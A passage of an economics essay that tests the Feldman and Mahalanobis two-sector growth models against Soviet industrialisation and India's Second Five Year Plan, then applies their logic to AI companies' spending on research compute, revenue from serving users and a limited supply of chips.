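AI companies publish too little for anyone to test Feldman's arithmetic on them, but the Soviet Union came close to trying it. In the 1930s its government put a much larger share of new machines into the capital-goods sector than before, and outside the war years the economy grew fast until about 1970. Growth then slowed, even though the country kept adding machines quickly. Economists disagree about how much of the early growth came from the higher reinvestment share, and about why extra machines later added so little output. Both disputes are partly about labour, which Feldman assumed would never run short.

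### Feldman's proposal and Stalin's policy

Feldman was also in a hurry. *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* quotes his view that the country had "ten or at the maximum fifteen years" to rebuild its economy. But his equations are about machines, and they don't require collective farms or forced deliveries of grain.

Stalin's government went much further. Under the New Economic Policy (NEP) of the 1920s, peasants had farmed for themselves and sold food on a market. From 1929 the government forced them into collective farms and made the farms hand over much of their output at prices it set. It also launched too many industrial projects at once for the economist Bazarov, and *The Disappearance of Planning in the Plan* recounts that he warned Gosplan in February 1929 of "a chaos guaranteed in advance".

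Scholars disagree about how far Feldman influenced these policies. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, call his model the theoretical basis for them. Kontorovich (2013), in *The Preobrazhenskii-Feldman Myth and the Soviet Industrialization*, replies that Soviet leaders gave other reasons. In 1927, a year before Feldman's report, a party congress told planners to give most attention to the industries that mattered for defence. In 1933 Stalin argued that without heavy industry the country would have been unarmed against better-armed enemies. In *The Military Origins of Soviet Industrialization* (2015), Kontorovich again finds no evidence in Soviet sources that Feldman helped devise the strategy.

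Kontorovich seems to be right about the origin, since a report from 1928 cannot explain a resolution from 1927, though leaders may exaggerate a foreign threat to justify hardship. Feldman's clearest influence was on the preliminary draft of the long-term plan. According to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, officials rejected his criticisms and relied on "intuition".

The government's motive also affects whether consumers eventually benefit. Factories that make tractors can make tanks, but tanks don't add to later production. A country that enlarges its capital-goods sector to arm itself may never get the extra consumer goods that Feldman predicted.

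### Allen's simulations

The economic historian Robert Allen has made the most detailed attempt to measure what the higher reinvestment share achieved. His *A Multi-Sector Simulation Model of Soviet Economic Development* (1997) starts from Domar's version of Feldman's model and adds agriculture, services and a labour market. In the model, factories need workers as well as machines, and villagers move to the towns when townspeople consume more than they do. New investment comes into use over three years. The model subtracts weapons from the capital-goods sector's output before dividing the rest between the sectors.

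The reinvestment share, λ, was 7 per cent in the 1920s and 23 per cent by the mid-1930s. Allen ran the model with these two values and two in between, under three sets of institutions. In two of them, factories have "soft budgets", meaning the state bank covers their losses, so managers chasing output targets hire workers who add less to output than they cost. In the third, factories maximise profit and some people stay unemployed. The table gives simulated output for 1939 in billions of 1937 roubles. It comes from Allen's *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, a summary of his book *Farm to Factory*.

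| Reinvestment share | Collective farms, soft budgets | NEP farming, soft budgets | NEP farming, profit-maximising factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 270 | 285 | 241 |
| 12 per cent | 294 | 304 | 253 |
| 17 per cent | 322 | 324 | 269 |
| 23 per cent | 365 | 348 | 290 |

Actual output was 201 billion roubles in 1928 and 345 billion in 1939. In the model, raising λ from 7 to 23 per cent with profit-maximising factories adds 21 per cent to 1939 output. Soft budgets then add 20 per cent, and collective farms another 5 per cent. The gain from collective farms is smaller than the model's error. The simulation that includes them overshoots actual output by nearly 6 per cent, while the NEP simulation with soft budgets comes within 1 per cent.

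The effect on capital is larger. In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001), the higher λ raises the 1939 capital stock outside agriculture by 59 per cent, from 163 to 259 billion roubles, again with profit-maximising factories. Allen describes this as a jump of 90 per cent, but that figure is the growth since 1928.

Allen also estimates that actual consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. In his simulations, a higher λ leaves people consuming more by 1940, so the gain Feldman promised arrives within a decade. With Mahalanobis's figures for India, it takes 24 years. The difference is probably due mainly to βk. By Allen's figures for 1928, capital worth 9.7 billion roubles produced 12.0 billion roubles of producer goods a year, a βk of 1.24, or 11 times India's. With that ratio and no delays, Feldman's equations imply that consumption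 under a 23 per cent share overtakes consumption under a 7 per cent share in less than two years.

Capital can be this productive only when plenty of people are available to work with it. The Soviet Union had them, because its farms employed far more workers than they needed. Allen found that the average farm in similar parts of North America was eight times as large, with about the same yield per hectare. Moving a villager to a factory therefore reduced food output very little. Harrison similarly concludes in *Primary Accumulation in the Soviet Transition* that mobilising labour for industry apparently mattered more than mobilising goods.

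Allen's model uses Feldman's rule for dividing investment, so its results are not an independent test of Feldman. Allen also assumed that doubling the capital stock outside agriculture raises productivity there by 19 per cent, on top of what the extra machines produce, which gives a higher λ a built-in advantage.

Allen's NEP simulations also assume that there is no famine and that farm output in 1933 is 51 per cent higher than under collectivisation. In a review that Nintil quotes, Mark Harrison objects that soft budgets and free peasant markets could not have lasted together. Factories with soft budgets were already causing shortages in the late 1920s, and peasants who could find little to buy sold less food. This is a serious objection to Allen's claim that the Soviet Union could have industrialised almost as fast without collectivisation, though a government might have managed it with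 less extreme targets.

### The comparison with Tsarist Russia

Cheremukhin and colleagues compare Stalin's economy with the one Russia might have had under the Tsars. Their model has two sectors, agriculture and everything else. They calculate how workers, capital and goods would move in a market without obstacles, then measure how far the data differ from that. Each gap works like a tax. A large gap between factory and farm wages, for example, implies something kept people from leaving farms. They construct the Tsarist alternative by extending the average gaps and productivity trends of 1885–1913 to 1940 and beyond.

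They express the results as a share of consumption:

- Between 1928 and 1940, people under Stalin were worse off by the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption.
- People born in 1940 were better off by 16.5 per cent over their lifetimes, because fewer obstacles kept labour and capital out of industry.
- An imaginary consumer who was born in 1928 and lived forever would have lost 1 per cent.

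The first figure overstates the effect of Stalin's policies. It includes a 14 per cent loss of consumption that arises because, after a world war, a revolution and a civil war, the country had less capital in 1928 than the Tsarist trend implies. If the effects are additive, subtracting this loss leaves about 10 points attributable to his policies.

Sergei Guriev, one of the four economists, writes in Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* that 87 per cent of workers were in agriculture when industrialisation began, but they produced only 48 per cent of output. If productivity in each sector had stayed constant, moving 20 per cent of all workers into industry would have raised output by 69 per cent. But Cheremukhin and colleagues find that productivity fell by 19 per cent in agriculture between 1928 and 1932, and by 33 per cent in the rest of the economy between 1928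 and 1933. By 1940 Soviet output was only slightly above the extended Tsarist trend.

Other comparisons look worse for Stalin. A consumer born in Japan in 1928 was about 31 per cent better off than one born in Russia. A continued NEP would have done about as well as Stalin if productivity had grown at the Tsarist rate, and 20 per cent better if it had grown at the Japanese rate. Guriev adds that without monopolies and barriers to new firms in industry, the Tsarist economy could have reached output per head about 50 per cent above the actual Soviet level in 1940.

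These results contradict Allen's mostly because he expects much less growth from a continued Tsarist economy. He thinks Tsarist growth depended on high wheat prices, which later collapsed, and that Russia would therefore have ended up more like Latin America than Japan. Extending the 1885–1913 trend through the Depression does seem optimistic, but Allen's link between capital and efficiency looks just as optimistic if industrial productivity really fell by a third.

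Cheremukhin and colleagues do not test Feldman's claim about λ either. Output from their non-agricultural sector can be used as either machines or consumer goods, so their model does not distinguish machines that make machines from machines that make consumer goods. They do test a related idea, the "Big Push", in which moving many resources into industry at once makes industry more productive. The published version of their work, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2017), finds no evidence that this effect was a major source of Soviet growth.

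The Soviet record therefore supports Feldman on the narrow point that a country with idle labour can make more machines by reinvesting the ones it has, without exporting wheat to buy them. It is much weaker evidence that this was the best way for Russia to industrialise.

### People missing from the totals

Peasants revolted against collectivisation, and in March 1930 alone 1.4 million people took part in more than 6,500 riots. The famine of 1932–33 then killed millions. In 1937 and 1938, years when consumption per head was relatively high in Allen's figures, state terror caused about a million excess deaths, according to a review by Michael Ellman that Nintil quotes. The state also sent more than a million people to labour camps.

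Feldman's equations include total consumption but not how it is divided among people, so the famine year of 1932 would look almost the same in his model as 1929, when there was no famine. Allen estimates that the Soviet Union had about 2,020 calories per person per day in 1932 and 2,030 in 1929. He concludes that people starved because of how the government distributed food.

Average consumption can even rise when people die. Suppose 100 people consume 100 units of food, five die, and production falls to 97 units. Consumption per head rises by 2 per cent. Cheremukhin and colleagues use a single representative consumer and acknowledge that this hides most of the repression and the famine, which mainly struck the countryside. They regard their estimate of the loss as a minimum.

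In Allen's model, terror slightly increases growth because it drives people from the villages into factories. That may be right about output, but a model that counts deportation only as a source of labour cannot be used to judge whether the policy was worthwhile. The crossing point has the same problem because it compares only total consumption, and later consumption could not compensate people who had starved.

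### When labour ran short

By about 1970 nearly everyone had a job. The table shows average yearly growth rates in per cent, which Allen takes from an earlier version of Ofer's *Soviet Economic Growth*.

| | 1928–40 | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Capital | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Labour | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

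Soviet capital grew by 6.3 per cent a year in the early 1980s. In Feldman's model output would have grown at the same rate, because each sector's output–capital ratio is constant. Soviet output grew by only 2.0 per cent a year, so the average ratio was falling by about 4 per cent a year. Ofer reports that consumers' share of output fell from 73 per cent in 1928 to 55 per cent in 1980.

Martin Weitzman proposed an explanation in 1970, the year before his paper on shiftable capital. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. If σ is zero, every machine needs its operator and a machine without one produces nothing. If σ is 1, extra machines always add something useful, even when the number of workers is constant. Weitzman's production function is

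Y = A × (hK^(−p) + (1 − h)L^(−p))^(−1/p)

where K is capital, L is labour, and σ equals 1/(1 + p). From Soviet data he estimated that h was 0.639 and σ about 0.4. The next table shows how much output rises in this function each time capital doubles while labour stays constant. The starting point of 1 is the level of capital per worker at which capital and labour both have an index of 1.

| Capital per worker | Extra output if σ = 0.4 (per cent) | Extra output if σ = 1 (per cent) |
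|---|---|---|
| From ¼ to ½ | 85 | 56 |
| From ½ to 1 | 67 | 56 |
| From 1 to 2 | 43 | 56 |
| From 2 to 4 | 21 | 56 |
| From 4 to 8 | 9 | 56 |

One equation therefore accounts for both the success and the slowdown. Doubling capital nearly doubles output while capital is scarce, as in Feldman's model, but adds almost nothing once capital is plentiful. Even unlimited capital could only double output from its starting level. When Allen put this equation into a simple growth model with the actual Soviet investment rates, the model's output per head in 1989 was within 10 per cent of the real figure, although he left out the Second World War.

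Other evidence suggests that there were too few workers for the machines. The share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1985. Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, cites a Gosplan specialist's estimate that in the late 1980s about a quarter of industrial capital had nobody to operate it.

In 1995 the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer repeated Weitzman's estimate with later data and again found a σ of about 0.4. In their figures, which Popov reproduces, whether productivity growth declined depends on σ. If σ is 1, it fell from 2.8 per cent a year in the 1950s to −0.2 per cent in the 1980s. It stayed between 1.1 and 1.2 per cent over the same period if σ is 0.4, and the slowdown came entirely from piling up capital.

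### Rival explanations

Japan is the main difficulty for Weitzman's account. By 1989 it was investing 38 per cent of its output and the Soviet Union 35 per cent. Japan's output per head was lower than the Soviet Union's in 1950 but two and a half times as high by 1989. Estimates of σ for Japan and other rich countries are often 1 or more. Since machines work the same way everywhere, Allen thinks bad investments make the Soviet σ look lower than it is. If planners spend heavily on projects that yield nothing, the data will show capital rising without a matching rise in output, whatever the true value of σ.

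His best example is steel. Between 1975 and 1985, capital in the industry rose by 55 per cent, employment by 9 per cent and output by only 10 per cent. Planners were refitting old mills instead of building large new ones as Japan did. They also spent heavily on mines and oil fields in Siberia as those in the west of the country ran down. In electricity, where neither problem was serious, capital rose 1.7-fold and output 1.5-fold.

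Popov also blames the planners, but for the opposite mistake. He thinks they built too many new plants and neglected old ones, because replacing a machine stops production for a while and puts the output target at risk. Soviet industry retired 2 to 3 per cent of its capital a year in the 1980s, compared with 4 to 5 per cent in US manufacturing. The share of equipment over 20 years old rose from 8 per cent in 1970 to 14 per cent in 1989. On this view, a planned economy does well for about 30 years, until its first machines start to wear out.

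The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Allen's figures for spending on old plants include their expansion, which Popov counts with new construction. A mill that added a production line but kept its worn-out furnaces would support both accounts.

Defence may also have contributed to the slowdown. US intelligence estimated that military spending rose from 12 per cent of output in the late 1960s to 16 per cent in the early 1980s. Moving the extra 4 points into investment would not have helped much, because investment was achieving so little. But the military also took many of the best engineers, and the number of new civilian technologies fell. Allen calculates that if this diversion of engineers caused the whole drop in productivity growth, it explains over half of the slowdown, which he treats as an upper limit. The explanation works only if σ is near 1, because otherwise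 productivity growth did not drop.

Most Western specialists blamed weak incentives. A manager who introduced a new product lost output during the changeover and might lose a bonus, while much of the benefit went to customers. Easterly and Fischer objected that these incentives were decades old and did not suddenly change around 1970. But the same incentives could have done more damage later. Ofer points out that central planning was fairly simple in a primitive economy and became harder as products multiplied, and that the country found it increasingly difficult to borrow Western technology cheaply.

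The timing of the slowdown is also less clear than it appears from the growth rates. Harrison finds in *Trends in Soviet Labour Productivity, 1928–1985* that postwar recovery explains both the fast growth of the 1950s and the slower growth of the 1960s, and that a clear break comes only in the 1970s.

The end of surplus labour probably set off the slowdown, and bad investment made it much worse. While labour was idle, almost any new factory added to output. Afterwards, a new factory raised output only if its workers produced more there than in their previous jobs, and the planners were bad at choosing such projects.

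### Scarce human tasks in labour's old role

If machines could do all human work, Feldman's assumption of unlimited labour would hold again, because factories could produce their own workforce. Output would then grow in proportion to capital, at the rates already estimated for an automated economy. The Soviet reserve of rural labour shrank as villagers moved to factories, but labour would not run short in an automated economy because robots could help make more robots. Energy or materials might still limit growth.

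With partial automation, the tasks that only people can do would take labour's old place. Suppose σ between machine tasks and human tasks is 0.4, and human tasks make up a fraction b of all costs at the start. If the number of people doing each task stays the same, unlimited machines can multiply output by at most

b^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Output can rise to at most 1.6 times its present level if human tasks account for half of all costs, 4.6 times if they account for 10 per cent, and 22 times if they account for 1 per cent. These limits would be higher if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks.

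In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a model of this kind to project US growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy develop as the computer industry has, output becomes infinite in the model around 2060, but only once machines take over the last human tasks.

The strongest reason to take this seriously is that substituting capital for labour looks difficult outside the Soviet Union too. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young that puts σ at 0.4 to 0.5, close to Weitzman's figure. This casts doubt on Allen's claim that 0.4 is unusually low. It also suggests that capitalist economies kept growing partly because their firms regularly found new tasks for machines.

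People who expect full automation can reply that both projections base their pace on past technologies that could each do only a few things. An AI that learns most office work within a few years would not follow the past pace of the computer industry, let alone that of the whole economy. The historical data are also rough, since Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify the tasks that firms had automated. But faster automation would not remove the bottleneck if a few tasks still needed a person, whether for technical reasons or because the law or customers required one.

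An AI company could reach the same limit in its research. If staff still have to decide which experiments are worth running, extra compute will eventually sit idle until they decide, much as Soviet machines sat idle for lack of operators. Progress per chip would fall, and the company, like Soviet planners, would have to work out whether the cause was a shortage of people or poor projects.

The remedy for a shortage of workers is to automate more of their tasks. If human tasks make up 10 per cent of costs, extra machines can raise output at most 4.6-fold, however many are added. Automating half of those tasks raises the limit to 7.4-fold, even if the workers who did them find no other work.

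## India's Second Plan, trade, and the sale of AI services

India's government wanted the Soviet Union's rapid industrialisation without its methods. As Balakrishnan explains in *Nehru and the Economy* (2015), Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister from 1947 to 1964, accepted slower growth to preserve democracy and would not force peasants into collective farms. India also traded with the rest of the world, although Mahalanobis's model assumed no foreign trade. That assumption also fails for an AI company, which buys its chips from other firms and pays for them partly by serving users.

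### Four sectors instead of two

The two-sector model cannot show how many jobs a plan will create, which mattered a great deal in a country with mass rural unemployment. For his draft of the Second Plan, Mahalanobis therefore kept the capital-goods sector and split the consumer-goods sector into three:

- factories that make consumer goods
- small and household industries, such as hand-weaving, together with agriculture
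- services such as health and education

For each sector, Mahalanobis estimated the output–capital ratio, β, and the investment needed to employ one more worker, θ. If total investment is I and a sector receives a share λ of it, the sector adds λ × β × I to income and λ × I/θ to employment. Household industry was supposed to provide many of the jobs, because equipping a handloom weaver costs far less than equipping a steelworker.

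Katano's review in *Book Reviews* lists the model's twelve equations. Four give the extra income in each sector, and four give the extra jobs. Two make these add up to the government's targets for income and employment, one makes the investment shares add up to 1, and the last sets the capital-goods share at one third. There are also twelve unknowns, so once the government had chosen its targets, the equations determined how much investment each sector should receive.

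The draft aimed for growth of about 5 per cent a year. The Planning Commission's *The Second Five Year Plan* (1955), a tentative framework from the same month, estimated the necessary investment at Rs 56 billion to Rs 88 billion.

Nobody has found a calculation behind the one-third share. Bhagwati and Chakravarty think it was arbitrary. Balakrishnan believes that Nehru and Mahalanobis set it by judging how much hardship people could reasonably bear, which is plausible but hard to confirm. The actual share was 36 per cent, and Mahalanobis estimated in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that it would be 39 per cent in the Third Plan.

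The Japanese economist Ryutaro Komiya found a more basic problem with Mahalanobis's allocation. With the same total investment, planners could have had more income, more jobs or both by moving money among the three consumer sectors, although at least one of them would then have received nothing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Rs 1,000 invested in household industry adds Rs 900 to yearly income and creates four jobs, while the same sum invested in factories adds Rs 400 and creates one job. Moving money from factories to household industry would then increase both income and employment.

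Mahalanobis replied that the model was a practical tool and that it was "not logical to wait an indefinite time" for a perfect solution. The reply is weak because the calculation was easy and his institute had people who could do it. Bhagwati and Chakravarty conclude that he had chosen the allocation on other grounds and added the model to make it respectable.

A better defence is that people would not have bought so much hand-woven cloth. But Mahalanobis could not use this defence, because his model left out demand. Once Sen added demand to the four-sector version, the government could no longer choose targets for both income and employment.

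Milton Friedman, who advised India's finance minister in late 1955, objected to combining heavy industry with handicrafts. In a memorandum that Open Magazine's *Planning Omissions* quotes, he warned that heavy industry would have too little labour for its capital and handicrafts too little capital for their labour, while small and medium-sized factories went short of both.

### The payments crisis

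The economy grew by 4.0 per cent a year during the Second Plan, below the target but slightly faster than the 3.7 per cent of the First Plan. Growth fell short because each rupee invested produced less than Mahalanobis had assumed, not because too little was invested. His figures for the plan as carried out imply total investment of about Rs 57 billion, close to the lower figure in the framework.

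The yearly figures, which Bhagwati and Srinivasan (1975) give in *An Overview*, were much less steady than the average.

| | 1955–56 | 1956–57 | 1957–58 | 1958–59 | 1959–60 | 1960–61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income (Rs billion, 1960–61 prices) | 108.9 | 115.1 | 113.2 | 122.3 | 124.5 | 132.8 |
| Domestic saving (per cent of income) | 9.1 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Foreign aid (per cent of income) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
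| Food prices (1950–51 = 100) | 77 | 91 | 95 | 102 | 106 | 107 |
| Gold and foreign exchange, end of first calendar year ($ million) | 1,881 | 1,463 | 942 | 722 | 814 | 670 |

Investment expanded too fast in the plan's first year, and India had to pay for much of the equipment in foreign currency. A country that wants to make its own machines usually has to import machines first. India's exports could not cover the cost of this equipment. They came to $1,276 million in 1955 and $1,221 million in 1958, while reserves fell by more than 60 per cent.

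The government responded by severely limiting imports. Eckaus (1967), in *Planning in India*, notes that the shortage of foreign exchange affected projects mainly one by one, depending on whether each could find foreign finance. A model with a single total for investment could not have shown which projects would stall.

In 1957–58 domestic saving was 5.5 per cent of income and aid was 2.4 per cent. The fall in reserves during 1957 added roughly 2 per cent, bringing the total to about 10 per cent, close to the investment rate at the start of the plan. Foreign money and past savings therefore paid for nearly half of that year's investment. Balakrishnan reports that the government had expected foreign assistance to cover only 5 per cent of the plan's budget.

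Food was short too. Food prices rose 18 per cent in the first year and 39 per cent over five years, compared with 24 per cent for manufactured goods. Much of the aid was surplus American food, which was worth 1.4 per cent of national income by 1960–61.

The plan changed what India produced. Industrial output grew by nearly 7.5 per cent a year, and output of capital goods more than doubled between 1960 and 1965. But Millennium Post's *Economic Planning Series* reports that the plan missed its employment goals.

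Balakrishnan defends the period by comparing growth rates. Between 1950 and 1964, India's economy grew by 4.1 per cent a year, China's by 2.9 per cent and South Korea's by 6.1 per cent. In the last decades of British rule, India's had grown by 0.9 per cent a year. These figures show that the Nehru years were not wasted. They are weaker evidence for the model, because independence brought many other changes, including much more public investment of every kind.

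### Food for workers and saving for machines

C. N. Vakil and P. R. Brahmananda, two economists in Bombay, thought Mahalanobis had chosen the wrong scarce good. India had millions of people on farms that did not need them, and these people could build roads and irrigation canals if somebody fed and clothed them while they worked. Vakil and Brahmananda called such necessities wage goods and wanted the plan to produce more of them. According to Balakrishnan's *Visible Hand* (2007), Brahmananda later named "corn and clothing" as the main ones.

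Their argument includes a multiplier. Suppose a labourer ate one unit of food on the farm and needs 1.2 units on a building site. If the government can collect 0.8 of the unit he no longer eats at home, it has to find only 0.4 units more for each worker. A stock of 100 units can then support 250 workers, compared with 83 if the farm families eat everything he leaves behind.

Bhagwati and Chakravarty object that Vakil and Brahmananda assumed labour could make capital goods without equipment. A labourer can dig a canal with little more than a spade, but he cannot make a turbine that way, so India would still have needed machines. This objection limits what the wage-goods plan could have achieved, but it does not answer the criticism that Mahalanobis's model made no provision for feeding workers.

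Balakrishnan replies to the related charge that planners neglected farming. Agriculture and irrigation received 22.7 per cent of public investment over the first three plans, more than industry's 17.2 per cent. Output from farming and related activities grew by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 0.4 per cent under the British. He adds that food stayed cheap relative to other goods for most of the period, which suggests that wage goods did not hold growth back. Food did stay cheap if the comparison starts in 1950–51, but during the Second Plan its price rose by about 12 per cent relative to manufactures, even with American shipments, which supports Vakil and Brahmananda's argument for those years.

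B. R. Shenoy, the only dissenter on the government's panel of about 20 economists, predicted the payments crisis. Bauer (1998), an admirer, quotes his 1955 note in the memorial lecture *B. R. Shenoy*. Shenoy thought the planners overestimated how fast income would grow and how much of it people would save. The government would have to create money to cover the shortfall. People would spend it on goods the country could not supply, so either prices would rise or imports would drain the reserves.

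Both happened. Wholesale prices rose 35 per cent in five years, partly because they had been unusually low in 1955–56. Shenoy also made the broader claim that such a poor country might be able to raise saving steeply only under "a totalitarian regime", but this was less accurate. Domestic saving reached 12 per cent of income in 1965–66 under an elected government, though that took a decade and generous foreign help.

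### Buying machines with cloth

A country can make its own machines, or it can weave cloth, sell it abroad and buy machines with the money. Bhagwati and Chakravarty suggest that Mahalanobis ignored trade because, as a physicist and statistician, he equated more investment with more machines, and more machines with making more of them at home.

In the earlier example, Indian planners have new machines worth Rs 100 and put Rs 36 of them into the capital-goods sector. At a βk of 0.11, this yields another Rs 3.96 of machines a year. If they put the same Rs 36 into mills, at a βc of 0.53, it yields Rs 19.08 of cloth. At constant world prices, they can export that cloth for Rs 19.08 of machines, nearly five times as many. Consumers at home lose nothing, because the other Rs 64 of machines still supplies them.

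More generally, suppose a country makes no machines, exports a fraction e of its consumer goods and gets p rupees' worth of machines for each rupee of exports. Its growth rate is

e × p × βc

With an e of 0.10 and a p of 1, India would grow by 5.3 per cent a year, compared with 3.96 per cent under the plan. Trade also raises the upper limit on growth from βk, or 11 per cent, to p × βc, or 53 per cent. A country could reach that limit only by exporting everything, which would leave its people nothing to consume.

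With free trade, the reinvestment share, λ, no longer determines growth. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen doubted the use of such a share from the start. In his *Letter to P.C. Mahalanobis* (1954), he wrote that he saw no economic meaning in a fixed share for consumer-goods industries and would rather assume a fixed savings rate. He added that saving might change if India could hope for "important capital imports". Tinbergen's approach is better for a country that can trade freely, because such a country can turn whatever it saves into machines.

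India could not count on constant prices, however. Foreigners may buy more cloth only if it gets cheaper, which also lowers earnings on the cloth they already buy. If the elasticity of foreign demand is ε, meaning that a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by ε per cent, an extra rupee's worth of exports earns 1 − 1/ε rupees. Mills are a better source of machines than machine works as long as

1 − 1/ε > βk/βc

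With the Indian figures, βk/βc is 0.21, so ε has to be above 1.26. The extra cloth still buys Rs 9.54 of machines if ε is 2, but none if ε is 1.

These ratios make the mills look better than they should, because Mahalanobis's consumer-goods sector also included farms and clinics, whose output India could not easily sell abroad. Janata Weekly's *The Nehru Development Model* adds that India's main manufactured exports were jute and cotton textiles, which needed farmland. Exporting more of them would have meant growing less food, which is a serious objection for a country already short of it.

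Defenders of the plan also argued that world demand for Indian goods was stagnant. Bhagwati and Chakravarty suspect that the defenders came up with this argument after the plan was made. The plan examined exports only briefly, and India had had no trouble paying for imports during the First Plan. Bhagwati and Chakravarty are probably right about the planners' reasoning, but demand could still have been stagnant.

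The trade figures fit either view. Between 1955 and 1960, world exports rose by 36 per cent and India's by 4 per cent. If India had kept its share of world exports, it would have earned about $400 million more in 1960. Demand for tea, jute and cotton cloth may have grown more slowly than trade overall. But engineering goods and chemicals grew to over 10 per cent of Indian exports in the 1960s, so India had other goods to sell.

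### When export earnings stop growing

Sen and Raj (1961), in *Alternative Patterns of Growth under Conditions of Stagnant Export Earnings*, took up the case in which trade offers no easy escape. The two-sector equations show why the limit comes back. Suppose exports buy a constant amount of machines, F, every year. Total investment, I, is then domestic machine output plus F. Because F never changes, only domestic output can grow, and it grows by λkβk × I. So

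I(t) − I(t−1) = λkβk × I(t−1)

This is Mahalanobis's original equation. Trade raises the starting level of investment, but the growth rate is still λkβk. If export earnings do grow, investment eventually grows at their rate or at λkβk, whichever is higher. Indian exports grew by less than 1 per cent a year in the late 1950s, well below the 3.96 per cent given by λkβk, so in this model domestic machine-building determined the long-run growth rate of investment. If Indian exports had grown as fast as world exports, at more than 6 per cent a year, trade would have determined it instead.

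A country with fixed export earnings still has to choose what to import. The table shows how much extra yearly consumption India would get from spending Rs 1 billion a year in each of three ways, using India's βk of 0.11 and βc of 0.53. In the last row, the new machine works send all their output to the mills.

| What India imports every year | After 5 years (Rs billion) | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
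|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Machines for mills | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| Machines for machine works | 0.7 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 26.2 |

Importing equipment for machine works becomes the best choice after 18 years. Mahalanobis made the same argument about fertiliser in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. India could import grain, import fertiliser to grow the grain, import machinery for fertiliser factories, or build a factory to make that machinery. India had spent perhaps $2 billion on the first three over 15 years, and he thought it worth spending $100 million on the fourth.

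The American economist Robert Dorfman objected that people have to eat while the factory is being built, so the cost of importing grain and fertiliser in the meantime is part of the project's cost. Mahalanobis answered that India was already importing both for current needs, which was true but does not show that he had counted that cost.

### Selling services to buy chips

An AI company is in a better position to trade than India was. Its research compute doesn't make chips, so the company has to buy more, and serving users is one way to get the money.

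Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, half for research and half for serving customers. Each dollar of compute that serves customers brings in $3, and investors provide another $5 billion. The company then moves $1 billion of compute from research to customers. The new customers pay less, so this compute brings in only $2 billion. If we ignore wages and other costs, the results are as follows.

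| $ billion | Half of compute on research | 40 per cent on research |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute this year | 5 | 4 |
| Compute serving customers this year | 5 | 6 |
| Revenue | 15 | 17 |
| Money from investors | 5 | 5 |
| Compute next year | 20 | 22 |
| Research compute next year, if research gets half | 10 | 11 |

Next year's compute rises by 10 per cent because the company did less research. In Feldman's economy, moving machines from the capital-goods sector to the consumer-goods sector would have had the opposite effect. By the end of the second year, the company has also made up the research compute it gave up in the first.

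This leaves the company with a worse model. If the research equation's exponents, ε and φ, are both 0.5 and software normally doubles in efficiency every year, a 20 per cent cut in research compute makes the model about 6 per cent less efficient after a year than it would otherwise have been. With 10 per cent more compute, the company can still provide 3 per cent more service. But customers may care more about how the model compares with its rivals. If the weaker model reduces revenue per unit of compute by more than 9 per cent, next year's revenue will be lower than if the company had never made the change.

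Anthropic earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent serving customers in the first half of 2026, so the $3 in the example is not unreasonably high. But the relevant figure is the return on additional customers, which the company does not publish. Since companies order compute a year or two ahead, higher sales today may help mainly by persuading investors and suppliers to finance larger orders.

### When one company's gain is another's loss

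When the supply of chips is fixed, a single company can still buy more by outbidding others, who then get fewer. Suppose chipmakers can supply exactly 100 units next year, and five companies each have $20 billion to spend. Each company gets 20 units at $1 billion a unit. If one of them raises its budget to $22 billion, the price rises by 2 per cent. That company then gets about 21.6 units, and the other four get about 19.6 each.

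If all five raise their budgets to $22 billion, the price rises by 10 per cent and each gets 20 units again. They have all cut their research to earn more revenue, and the extra money has gone to the chipmakers. No company could have avoided this on its own, since one that kept its old budget would have got only about 18.5 units.

Over a longer period, chipmakers use some of the money to expand. If a 1 per cent higher price increases the supply of chips by 0.3 per cent, a 10 per cent increase in everyone's spending buys about 2 per cent more chips. If it increases supply by 3 per cent, the same increase in spending buys about 7 per cent more. The elasticity of supply therefore matters to the AI industry much as the elasticity of foreign demand mattered to India.

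Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $381 billion on capital goods in 2025 and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. They estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, a rise of 44 per cent. ASML planned to expand its output of lithography machines by 30 per cent that year. The two growth rates are not strictly comparable, because the firms also pay for buildings and power, and chip factories can switch some production from phones to AI. But if spending keeps growing faster than the capacity to make chips, some of it will raise prices instead of output.

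Export controls can bring the limit back for a single country. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. A Chinese company with plenty of revenue may therefore still depend on the chips that factories in China can make, which is close to the problem Feldman studied. Smuggling, renting compute abroad or buying weaker chips can loosen the limit, usually at a higher cost.

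The world as a whole has nobody to trade with. Revenue from users can encourage chipmakers to expand, but it cannot replace the factories, machine tools and power plants they need. The closed-economy assumption is therefore wrong for one AI company, partly right for an industry that is buying most of a scarce product, and right for the world.

### Investors in place of donors

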